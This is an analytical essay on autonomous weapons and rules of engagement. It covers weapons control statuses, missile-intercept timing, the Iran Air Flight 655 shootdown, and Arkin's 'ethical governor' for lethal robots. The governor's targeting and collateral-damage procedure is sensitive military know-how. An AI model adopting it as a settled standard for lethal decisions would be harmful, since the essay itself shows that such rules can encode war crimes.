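# Engagement Rules for Autonomous Weapons: Speed, Explainability and Accountability

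## What an engagement decision is and what is claimed for machines

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles about to hit a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Until recently, militaries used these systems almost entirely against missiles, aircraft, radars and warships, in places with few or no civilians. Better sensors and machine learning are now widening the range of targets and settings.

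Supporters argue that software can apply military orders faster and more consistently than frightened people can. Opponents answer that it will kill the wrong people in ways nobody foresaw, and that nobody will be properly accountable afterwards. Much of the dispute concerns the engagement, which is a single use of force against a selected target. It covers the short time from identification to firing.

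### The steps, and who can perform them

When a warship's radar picks up an echo low over the water, the first step is detection, which means separating a real object from the clutter reflected by waves. The second step is tracking, in which software joins successive echoes into a path with a speed and a heading. Machines have long done both jobs, and few people object.

Identification is harder. The crew needs to know what the object is and whose it is. They can send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, compare the object's height and route with agreed flight corridors, or look at it through a camera. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01.44*, a 2022 manual on short-range air defence, describes the task as highly complex, partly because friendly and enemy countries may fly the same type of aircraft. Then a person or a machine has to decide whether to shoot. The last steps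 are firing and assessing whether the shot worked and whether the ship needs to fire again.

A person can perform or approve any of these steps, and in principle so can a machine. On many ships, the software detects and tracks while an officer identifies and decides. The Phalanx gun can do all of them. The U.S. Navy's official fact file, *MK 15* (2021), lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the functions the gun performs on its own. The argument about autonomy is mostly about the two middle steps, identifying and deciding.

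Attacks that a headquarters plans in advance follow a longer process. Sari describes how NATO staffs start with a large pool of candidate targets and repeatedly narrow it by applying political limits, intelligence checks, legal review and military priorities. Even after approval, the crew carrying out the strike must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. For unexpected targets, the staff compresses this process into a sequence called "find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess".

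Software already does parts of this work. The Pentagon's Project Maven finds and classifies objects in video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora system reportedly checks whether a suspect's phone is at a particular address. Both are decision-support systems, which inform a person's decision and apply no force themselves. Judging whether an intelligence source is credible has proved harder to automate, and Sari finds no existing system that automates the whole selection process.

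Before launching an autonomous weapon, people choose a category of target, such as a type of tank. The weapon's sensors and software then search for and pick out a particular object that matches. Much of the confusion about whether "the machine chooses" comes from treating these two choices as one.

### Rules of engagement and the law

Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority that tell forces when, where, against whom and how they may use force. They come from one side's own chain of command, which can tighten or relax them overnight for reasons unrelated to legality. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds every party to a war, and no commander can waive it. An enemy frigate on the high seas is a lawful target in wartime, but a government that wants to keep the war small may still forbid its captains to fire on one outside a declared zone.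 A captain who fires anyway disobeys orders but does not break the law of armed conflict. However, no order can make an unlawful attack lawful. NATO's target reviews therefore check both whether a target is lawful and whether attacking it fits the rules of engagement.

Three legal principles do most of the work in debates about autonomous weapons.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in fighting, and military objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of enemy soldiers driving ordinary utility trucks. A weapon set to strike trucks of that shape may well strike the same model carrying a fleeing family.

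Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose an enemy radar stands next to a full apartment block. The radar is a lawful target, but if the bomb will probably bring down the block, and the enemy has a spare radar a street away, the attack is unlawful. If the radar stood in an empty field, the attack would be lawful. There is no agreed formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and both can change from hour to hour.

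The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm before and during an attack. For example, a crew about to destroy a bridge sees a bus on it and waits for it to cross.

The third principle has led to a disagreement about timing. In the ICRC's view, only people can make the legal assessments, so before they switch the weapon on they must satisfy themselves that every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. Sari thinks this is incomplete, because the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, and nobody knows which object that is until the autonomous weapon has found it. On his reading, some of the verification remains to be done after launch, when only the machine can do it. If the ICRC is right, users have to keep areas small, missions short and targets unmistakable, because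 otherwise nobody could vouch for every possible strike. On Sari's view, the lawfulness of an attack depends partly on the quality of the machine's own checking.

### Hold, tight and free

Air defenders met a version of this problem long before anyone worried about artificial intelligence. Attacking aircraft arrive too fast, and at too many places, for a senior commander to approve every shot. The commander therefore sets the conditions for shooting in advance, for a given area and period, through what the U.S. Army calls a weapons control status. There are three:

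- **Weapons hold.** Units may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order from higher authority.
- **Weapons tight.** Units may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons free.** Units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

Weapons tight and weapons free differ on whether a crew may fire at an unknown aircraft. An airliner with a broken radio, for example, has not been confirmed as hostile or friendly. The crew may shoot it down under weapons free but must leave it alone under weapons tight.

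U.S. Air Force doctrine groups the status with air-raid warning levels and with fire control orders, which direct or stop individual engagements. "Hold fire" means stopping even missiles already in flight if that is technically possible, while "cease fire" lets them continue to the target. The Army manual also uses "autonomous" for a mode of control in which a human crew has lost all contact with headquarters and decides for itself under the last rules it received. An autonomous weapon beyond radio range is in much the same position, except that the crew can notice when those rules no longer fit the situation.

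Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, has proposed extending the scheme to autonomous weapons. In an opinion piece for Blaze Media (2026), he would allow a status of tight or free against warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared war, but would insist on hold in the centre of Tehran. The commander who sets the status would be responsible for the consequences, as with a crewed missile battery.

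This approach has much to recommend it, because it uses a vocabulary officers already know and names the decision. But a weapons control status only sets the authority to shoot and doesn't identify targets, so "tight" is only as safe as the means of labelling an object hostile. Thibeau would keep the permissive statuses for places where identification is easy, which is reasonable so long as the commander has judged the place correctly and it stays that way. Merchant ships crowd the Taiwan Strait in peacetime, for example, and they would have to be gone. Thibeau also reads "hold" more strictly than the Army does. He takes it to mean that a person authorises each engagement, whereas Army units under hold may still fire in self-defence. Somebody would have to decide what self-defence means for a machine with nobody on board.

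### What counts as autonomous, and where the person stands

The definition at the start of this section follows the US Department of Defense's. The ICRC's definition is very close, as is the wording that UN experts in Geneva settled on in 2026. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the definition is broad enough to include missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals, and even landmines, which select a victim by reacting to a footstep. They add, half-jokingly, that it could cover a combat dog.

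Unlike the broad definition, a narrower one may describe almost no existing machines. For years, Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard that hardly any weapon could have met. It then stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any.

The human role in an engagement decision varies. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can stop it. Some writers add a third arrangement, out of the loop, where the weapon runs without effective supervision. None of these arrangements guarantees careful judgement, because even a person in the loop may approve whatever the system recommends, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.

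The labels are hard to apply consistently to weapons such as Phalanx. The ICRC places close-in guns of this kind among supervised systems, since an operator can cancel or suspend an attack. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) puts Phalanx out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. Both descriptions are accurate, since the operator can stop the gun but may have only a few seconds to do so. Control requires enough time to understand what is happening and then act, and that time depends on the target as much as on the weapon.

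### The argument from speed

This is the oldest case for letting machines fire, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The Earth curves, so a ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. With the radar at height $h_1$ and the missile at height $h_2$, both in metres, the greatest detection distance in kilometres is roughly

$$d \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2})$$

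where the constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. Put the radar 20 metres above the sea and the missile at 5 metres, and the distance comes to about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in about 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second it takes 28.

The crew doesn't get all of that time. Suppose they want to destroy the missile while it is still eight miles (about 13 km) away, and their interceptor averages 900 metres per second. The interceptor needs about 14 seconds to get there. That leaves about 35 seconds to detect, track, identify and decide against the slower missile, but only about half a second against the faster one, which is too short for a human decision. The crew can gain time by accepting a closer interception, but then they have little or no time for a second try if the first misses.

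Something like the close version happened on 30 January 2024, when Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region, announced that the destroyer USS Gravely had shot it down with no injuries or damage. CNN's Brad Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, reported that the missile came as near as a mile before Phalanx destroyed it. In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), an official confirmed the use of the gun within a nautical mile of the ship. An account quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* said US destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers a mile in between five and six seconds, which leaves a person time to do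 very little. Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute, so it can fire about 400 in that time.

The Gravely incident is good evidence that a ship may need a defence that works on that timescale. It is weaker evidence that people are generally too slow, because the ship also carried longer-range weapons and the official would not tell Navy Times why the crew had not stopped the missile with them.

The time available also depends on where the sensor is. For the same radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the formula gives a range of about 235 km if the radar is powerful enough, or 13 minutes' warning of the slower missile. Better surveillance could therefore relieve some of the pressure to automate, but not all of it, because aircraft have to land and an enemy can fire twenty missiles at once.

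The argument for letting machines make engagement decisions is strongest in missile defence. The attacker sets the timetable and leaves the defender only seconds to respond. An incoming missile is always a military object, and nobody is on board. At sea there are usually few civilians nearby, and waiting may lead to the loss of the ship and its crew. A person can also make the important decision beforehand, by choosing when to switch the gun to automatic. The main danger is that the system misidentifies something else, such as a friendly aircraft, as a missile.

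Very little of this applies to a planned attack. The attacker chooses when to strike, and a bridge or an ammunition depot will still be there in an hour, which leaves time to check who is nearby. The ICRC argues that the legal duty to take precautions may require a slower weapon if the faster one leaves no time for anyone to intervene and the slower one is feasible and would spare civilians.

The difficult cases lie between the two, for instance a mobile missile launcher that stops for ten minutes and then drives back under cover. Ten minutes is too short for a full staff review but enough for one informed person to say yes or no. The short window is a reason to find and identify the launcher faster, with software if it helps, but a much weaker reason to remove the person who approves the shot. The case for removing that person would be stronger if the enemy had too many launchers for people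 to look at them all, or had jammed the radio link.

### The other claims, and the objections

Advocates make three further claims for machines. The first is consistency, since software applies a rule the same way at the end of a long watch as at the beginning. The second is traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a system sensed, computed and did, and who set it to do so. Soldiers do not always report what they have seen, and *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Traceability is different from explainability, which is the ability to give the actual reasons for a system's decision in terms a person can assess. The third claim is freedom from emotion, which Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command described in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their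 orders."

Critics' first objection concerns accountability. A machine cannot form a guilty intention, and it may seem unfair to punish the person who switched it on for something they could not have foreseen, so a wrongful death may leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Critics also expect errors from software faults, hacking, and situations unlike any the designers tested. Their third objection is that two opposing systems could react to each other and escalate a minor clash into a serious one before anyone on either side understood what was happening.

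## Iran Air Flight 655: human judgement under stress

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Humans made every important decision. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, recorded the airliner's flight second by second, so investigators could compare what the crew believed with the recorded data. Their findings are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), better known as the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led the inquiry.

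### The seven minutes

During the Iran-Iraq War, both countries attacked merchant ships in the Gulf, and in 1987 the US Navy began escorting tankers there. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit an American frigate, USS Stark, by mistake. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be fired on. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

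On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, closed on the boats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a course straight toward the fight. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What happened in the control room |
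|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles, sending a civilian code | An operator classifies it as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | An operator checks the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first warning, on a military frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same civilian code | An operator reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14s, and the label "F-14" goes up on the large display |
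| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles. An officer calls out that this may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | An operator reports that the aircraft is losing height |
| 06:54 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch, 8 miles and 13,500 feet at impact | The captain turns the firing key and two missiles leave the ship |

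The ranges and altitudes that reached the captain were accurate until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. After that, the ship's account no longer matched the tapes. In a message later that day, the ship reported an aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots and sending a military code. The tapes show that the aircraft climbed from take-off to impact, never flew much faster than 385 knots, and sent only its assigned civilian code.

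Several of the ship's crew sincerely remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet, and one told investigators he could not get the figure out of his mind. The aircraft did pass through that height, but only as it fell toward the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

### Why a climbing aircraft seemed to dive

The F-14 label arose from the way an operator used his identification equipment. The transponders on airliners of this type, which answer identification queries, could not send the military code in question. The operator selected Flight 655 on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, and the symbol followed it out to sea. But he had to move the area from which his equipment received replies by hand, and he left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, since atmospheric conditions that day carried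 radio signals unusually far. Aegis itself never attached a military code to the flight.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to fit new information to a story one already expects and to ignore or distort whatever does not fit.

The crew had reason to expect a military aircraft. Over the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Once the crew believed they were facing an F-14, they could interpret nearly everything about Flight 655 as support. It did not answer warnings, which is how a hostile pilot might behave. The ship picked up no radar signals from it, but F-14s could fly with their radar off, and the civilian code could be a disguise. The aircraft was about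 three miles from the centre line of its air corridor, which looked like manoeuvring even though it was well within the ten-mile limit.

The man who reported the descent thought the officer in charge of his section was inexperienced, so he took it on himself to keep everyone informed. By the end he was shouting. The captain's chief adviser on air defence repeated the reports as fact, although a readout in front of him showed the aircraft climbing. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

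Scenario fulfilment is plausible, but the medical officers arrived after the hearings had closed and said only that the concept could apply. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that someone heard range figures and took them for altitude. Because an approaching aircraft's range falls steadily, that person would have thought it was diving.

A third possibility is that the computer's reuse of a track number led the captain to confuse two aircraft. Flight 655 was first tracked as 4474, and Aegis then switched it to 4131, the number another American ship was using for it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the system gave the old number to a distant US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate data on that jet, which was descending at 450 knots. *The Vincennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, explores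 the same idea using Fogarty's data.

Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft carried the same number at once. But an old number could still have been reused, and his timeline lists an aircraft numbered 4474 at 06:52, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew attributed to the airliner. If a reused number caused a mix-up, the error began in the system's numbering, and the crew missed it because of what they expected to see.

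The ship's displays made the mistake harder to catch. Captain Will Rogers and his advisers followed the battle on four large screens, which could show an aircraft's course and speed but not its altitude. To see the altitude, somebody had to look at a smaller readout at a console. Rogers did not normally use his, and he had set his own screen to show the gunboats, which he thought were the more immediate danger. At 06:50 a shell jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. To aim the other, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment to the floor. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible air threat.

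USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, her captain judged that it was an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that USS Vincennes, which had Aegis, had a better picture. In fact, the crew of Vincennes was misreading the Aegis data. The captain of Sides had an easier task than Rogers, since he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was going to pass him by.

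### Whether a machine would have held fire

Supporters of autonomy can find plenty of evidence for their case in this record. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, "Blame fell not on the machines but on the men". Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone for information.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, drew a different conclusion in his review of the report. Aegis could not identify aircraft types and had never been advertised as able to. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe thought the captain would have had to treat it the same way. The difficulties he listed did not depend on a misread altitude: the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship, emitted no identifying signals and ignored warnings, all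 during a surface fight with very little time.

An autonomous system with perfect data might also have fired. Its data would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but whether it fired would have depended on its instructions for unidentified aircraft that keep approaching. Fogarty found that the engagement complied with the rules of engagement, given what the captain had heard. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been decisive, but Crowe doubted it. Accurate machine perception could have saved the airliner if Crist was right, but on Crowe's view, saving it required different rules or better means of identification.

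### What followed

On the day of the shootdown, President Reagan called it "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Fogarty recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. Crist approved most of the report but sent the air defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain. The letter was non-punitive and would not have gone on the officer's record. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, partly because publicity had defeated the purpose of a private letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed.

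By the time the Pentagon released the findings in August, the United States had apologised and told Iran it would compensate the victims' families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Iran brought a case before the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two countries settled in 1996. The settlement included $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian dead.

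Critics fear that autonomous weapons will open a responsibility gap. In the case of Flight 655, a named captain turned the firing key, and the tapes let investigators reconstruct most of what his operators did. The system did not save the console actions of the captain and his two closest advisers, so investigators could not establish what those three had been looking at. Nobody was punished, because the captain had reasonably trusted his subordinates, and they had honestly believed what they said.

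The result could have been different. Crist thought one officer had fallen short. Fogarty served on Crist's staff, and the command's naval commander in the Gulf had agreed to the shot, so an outside court might have been less forgiving. Having a human decision-maker makes punishment possible, but somebody must still be willing to impose it.

### Anger and misconduct

Stress aboard the Vincennes distorted what the crew perceived. A separate claim is that anger makes soldiers mistreat people they have identified correctly. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin cites evidence of both effects to argue that robots could behave better than soldiers.

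Much of the evidence on anger comes from the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV), which the US Army sent to Iraq in 2006 and which surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), written for the Army, reports that about 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to say so as those with low levels, and the same was true of soldiers who had seen heavy combat or screened positive for a mental health problem. The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* reports that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

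These findings are all self-reported. Soldiers may hide or exaggerate misconduct, and nobody checked their answers against events. The link with anger is also only a correlation. Hard fighting could produce both the anger and the opportunities for misconduct. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) notes that MHAT IV included no systematic statistical analysis of the factors behind misconduct.

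Later studies tried to separate them. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor, and that post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) was not a significant predictor once they controlled for combat. In *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War* (2013), Wilk, Bliese and colleagues reported coefficients of 0.30 for aggression, 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and 0.04 for PTSD, where zero would mean no association. The aggression result supports the claim about anger reasonably well, although the measures of aggression and of kicking people may partly overlap.

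People can also improve. Warner and colleagues assessed a session of 60 to 90 minutes in which officers and sergeants led their own troops in discussing film clips about ethical problems. Among soldiers surveyed before the training, 13.6% reported damaging property unnecessarily, against 5.0% of those surveyed three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to about 59%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who have just been taught the right answer may repeat it without having changed. Even so, a machine should be compared with a well-led, well-trained soldier.

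Software does not get angry, which would be a real advantage, but a smaller one than the surveys first suggest. Insults, kicks and broken property mostly happen on patrols and house searches, and an autonomous weapon that attacks from the air would do none of these things anyway. The main concern with such a weapon is whether it attacks the right targets, which MHAT IV barely addresses.

### When feeling restrains

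Emotion also stops people from killing. In *Looking Back on the Spanish War*, George Orwell described an enemy soldier who ran along a trench in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he did not shoot partly because he was a poor shot and had other things on his mind, and partly because a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"* recounts an experience of Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now writes on autonomous weapons. His sniper team was watching routes across the Afghan border when a farmer spotted them. They expected fighters to come, but a young girl came instead, apparently scouting for the Taliban, and the soldiers let her go. Scharre believes that the law allowed them to shoot her and that a robot might have done so. In a speech reported by Pulse, he asked how anyone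 would design a robot "to know the difference between what is legal and what is right". The Rangers did not need a rule to spare the girl. Programmers could forbid a robot to attack children, but they would have to think of that case, and all the others like it, beforehand.

Such restraint can matter for whole countries. In *AI weapons systems are already here*, Roth recalls that President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt fell in 2011 after his army made clear it would not fire on protesters, and argues that autonomous weapons would have lacked this restraint. The generals may have been protecting the army's own position as much as the crowd, but in either case Mubarak needed the consent of people who could refuse.

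Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) opens with a better-known refusal, by the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, while he was on duty, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Relations were very tense, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov doubted the alarm and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

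Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes were both expecting an attack. The crew misread accurate data from their ship's system, whereas Petrov recognised that the Soviet warning system was wrong. He spoke of a gut feeling, but he also reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and that the system was new. His case is usually told as a triumph of gut feeling, but it is better evidence for the value of knowing the wider situation than for the value of emotion as such. He also had several minutes to decide and, unlike the crew, was not in a gun battle.

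### Ramos and the case for keeping people in close combat

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgement by describing his own failure. In August 2009 he was leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

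Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants such software only to inform the person who decides. In his view, machines may cope in uncluttered settings such as the open ocean or structured airspace. Close ground combat is different because the same sight can mean several things. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling these apart requires an understanding of intent and context that statistical pattern-matching doesn't provide.

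In Ramos's own case, every input agreed, human judgement raised no doubt, and a machine with the same inputs would probably have fired too, so the case does not show that people are more accurate. It does show that agreement is weak evidence when the sources may share an error or influence one another. Four people on the Vincennes believed that the airliner was descending, and Crowe noted that they might not have reached that belief independently. Ramos's account more strongly supports having somebody who can answer for the decision, as he did within moments.

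He may also be too confident about identifying aircraft. People misidentified Flight 655 even though it was in structured airspace, inside its assigned corridor and sending its assigned transponder code. Automated air defences have since made fatal misidentifications too.

CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, notes that friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties in the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, and concludes that a human in the loop will not remove the risk to civilians. It reports better results from moving checks earlier, so that people make fewer decisions under pressure. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan began doing this in 2009. Several of Fogarty's recommendations were similar. He wanted altitude shown on the large screens, exercises in which some approaching aircraft behave like airliners, and radio warnings that quote an aircraft's transponder code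 so that the pilot knows the call is for him.

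## The ethical governor: rules of engagement written as code

People could settle every rule before a mission, away from the fighting, and leave software to apply the rules. Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed such a system between 2006 and 2009 with US Army funding. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that the grant was $300,000 over three years. Arkin told the magazine that the idea had been "a hard sell".

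Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes a project to survey opinion on lethal robots and to build an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement. The central component is the ethical governor, software that sits between a robot's controller and its weapons and blocks any shot that would break a written rule. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines from running too fast. Few advocates of autonomous weapons have described in such detail what they would build.

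### Better than soldiers, but not perfect

Arkin argues that using robots in war will save civilians if they break the law less often than soldiers do in similar circumstances. He does not expect them to behave perfectly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he gave six reasons for expecting robots to break the law less often than soldiers.

Arkin first argues that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a man approaching with something long in his hands must weigh the risk to his own life against the chance that the man is a farmer with a tool. A robot can wait for a better look, and if the man opens fire, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier. Robots would also feel no fear or anger, and they need not fall into scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin illustrates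 this with the USS Vincennes. He expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from many sources faster. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report violations by anyone in the team impartially, and its presence might discourage them.

Most of these advantages do not require the machine to make the decision. A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board either, so its crew can also wait without risking their lives. Better sensors and faster data processing can help a person who approves each shot, and cameras can record war crimes even when people control the weapons. The advantages specific to autonomy are speed and the absence of emotion and expectation at the moment of decision. Arkin himself cites abuses of Predator and Reaper drones by human operators, who were in no danger. These abuses support his view that people are a weak point, but they also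 suggest that removing the danger is not enough to make an attacker careful.

The argument from self-sacrifice is weaker when a robot fights beside people. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) rules out self-defence as an excuse for a robot that kills civilians, but leaves room for a robot to defend soldiers under attack. In that case, hesitation can again get a soldier killed.

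"Better than a soldier" is also a debatable standard. In the project's own survey, 66% of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude toward robots, and only 11% were women. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the public at large thinks, although one might have expected this group to be unusually easy to persuade.

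A practical reason for wanting a higher standard is that a fault in a robot's software is present in every copy, whereas soldiers make different mistakes. A fleet with a good average record could still do something terrible many times in one afternoon before anybody found the fault.

### The formal rule

In Arkin's formalism, a situation $s$ contains the objects the robot perceives. The perception software describes each object with a pair $(p, \lambda)$, where $p$ is a class, such as "combatant", and $\lambda$ is the software's certainty that the object belongs to that class. Before the mission, people set a threshold $\tau$ for each class. If $\lambda < \tau$, the robot may not attack the object.

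Let $P$ be the set of everything the robot could do, and $P_{\text{lethal}}$ the subset that uses lethal force. The constraint set $C$ contains the rules $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ that people have derived from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Some are prohibitions, $C_{\text{forbidden}}$, and others are obligations, $C_{\text{obligate}}$. A lethal response belongs to the permissible set, $P_{\text{l-ethical}}$, if it satisfies $C$ in every situation the robot can discern. This definition is Arkin's, and *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of university slides on the design, quotes it in full.

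The governor receives a proposed lethal response $\rho$ from the controller and applies a simple rule:

$$
\text{output} =
\begin{cases}
\rho & \text{if } \rho \in P_{\text{l-ethical}} \\
\varnothing & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the null response, in which the robot does not fire and carries on with its mission. "Ethical" here means only that a response complies with $C$, so if somebody writes a bad rule into $C$, an "ethical" response can still be a war crime.

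The obligations are the most unusual part. In an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, Arkin described starting from the assumption that the robot may never fire on its own. He would then add the law's prohibitions and, finally, a few clearly recognisable conditions for firing. He wanted those conditions to be obligations, not just permissions, so a robot may use lethal force only when its orders for that mission require it.

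Arkin's rule is stricter than "weapons tight", under which a crew may fire at an identified enemy but need not. It confines the robot to targets that somebody has explicitly ordered it to attack, so that person is easy to find afterwards. It also removes discretion: Scharre's sniper team was free to let the girl go, but a robot with an obligation to fire and no prohibition against it would fire unless its operator stopped it.

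### From sighting to shot

The procedure runs only while a commander has authorised lethal force, a military need exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. It then goes through these steps:

1. **Evidence.** The software turns sensor data, maps and mission details into statements such as "target within kill zone", a kill zone being an area that commanders have approved for attacks. It works these out afresh on every cycle.
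2. **Identification.** If certainty about the target falls short of the threshold, the robot does not engage. It may manoeuvre for a better view.
3. **Prohibitions.** A single prohibition that applies is enough to block the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports the problem and looks for another plan.
4. **Obligations.** At least one must apply. If none does, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
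5. **Collateral damage.** The software searches for a weapon and an aim point that would destroy the target at an acceptable cost.
6. **Engagement and report.** The robot fires if the search succeeds, and reports its status either way.

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the responsible constraint to the robot's planning software and the operator. Each constraint includes a formal condition for the computer, a description for people, and a note of whether it comes from the law or from the rules of engagement. For instance, the constraint protecting cultural sites applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark.

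The collateral damage step begins with the most effective weapon. For each release position that would destroy the target, the software checks the prohibitions again and adds up the expected damage to buildings and people, a total labeled "carnage" in the program. It keeps the position with the lowest total and compares that total with a table of limits for five levels of military necessity, from 1 for the least important targets to 5 for the most important. At level 1 the robot may cause no collateral damage, at level 2 a low amount, at levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and at level 5 a high amount. If the damage exceeds the limit, the software tries a less effective weapon, and the robot does not fire if no weapon passes.

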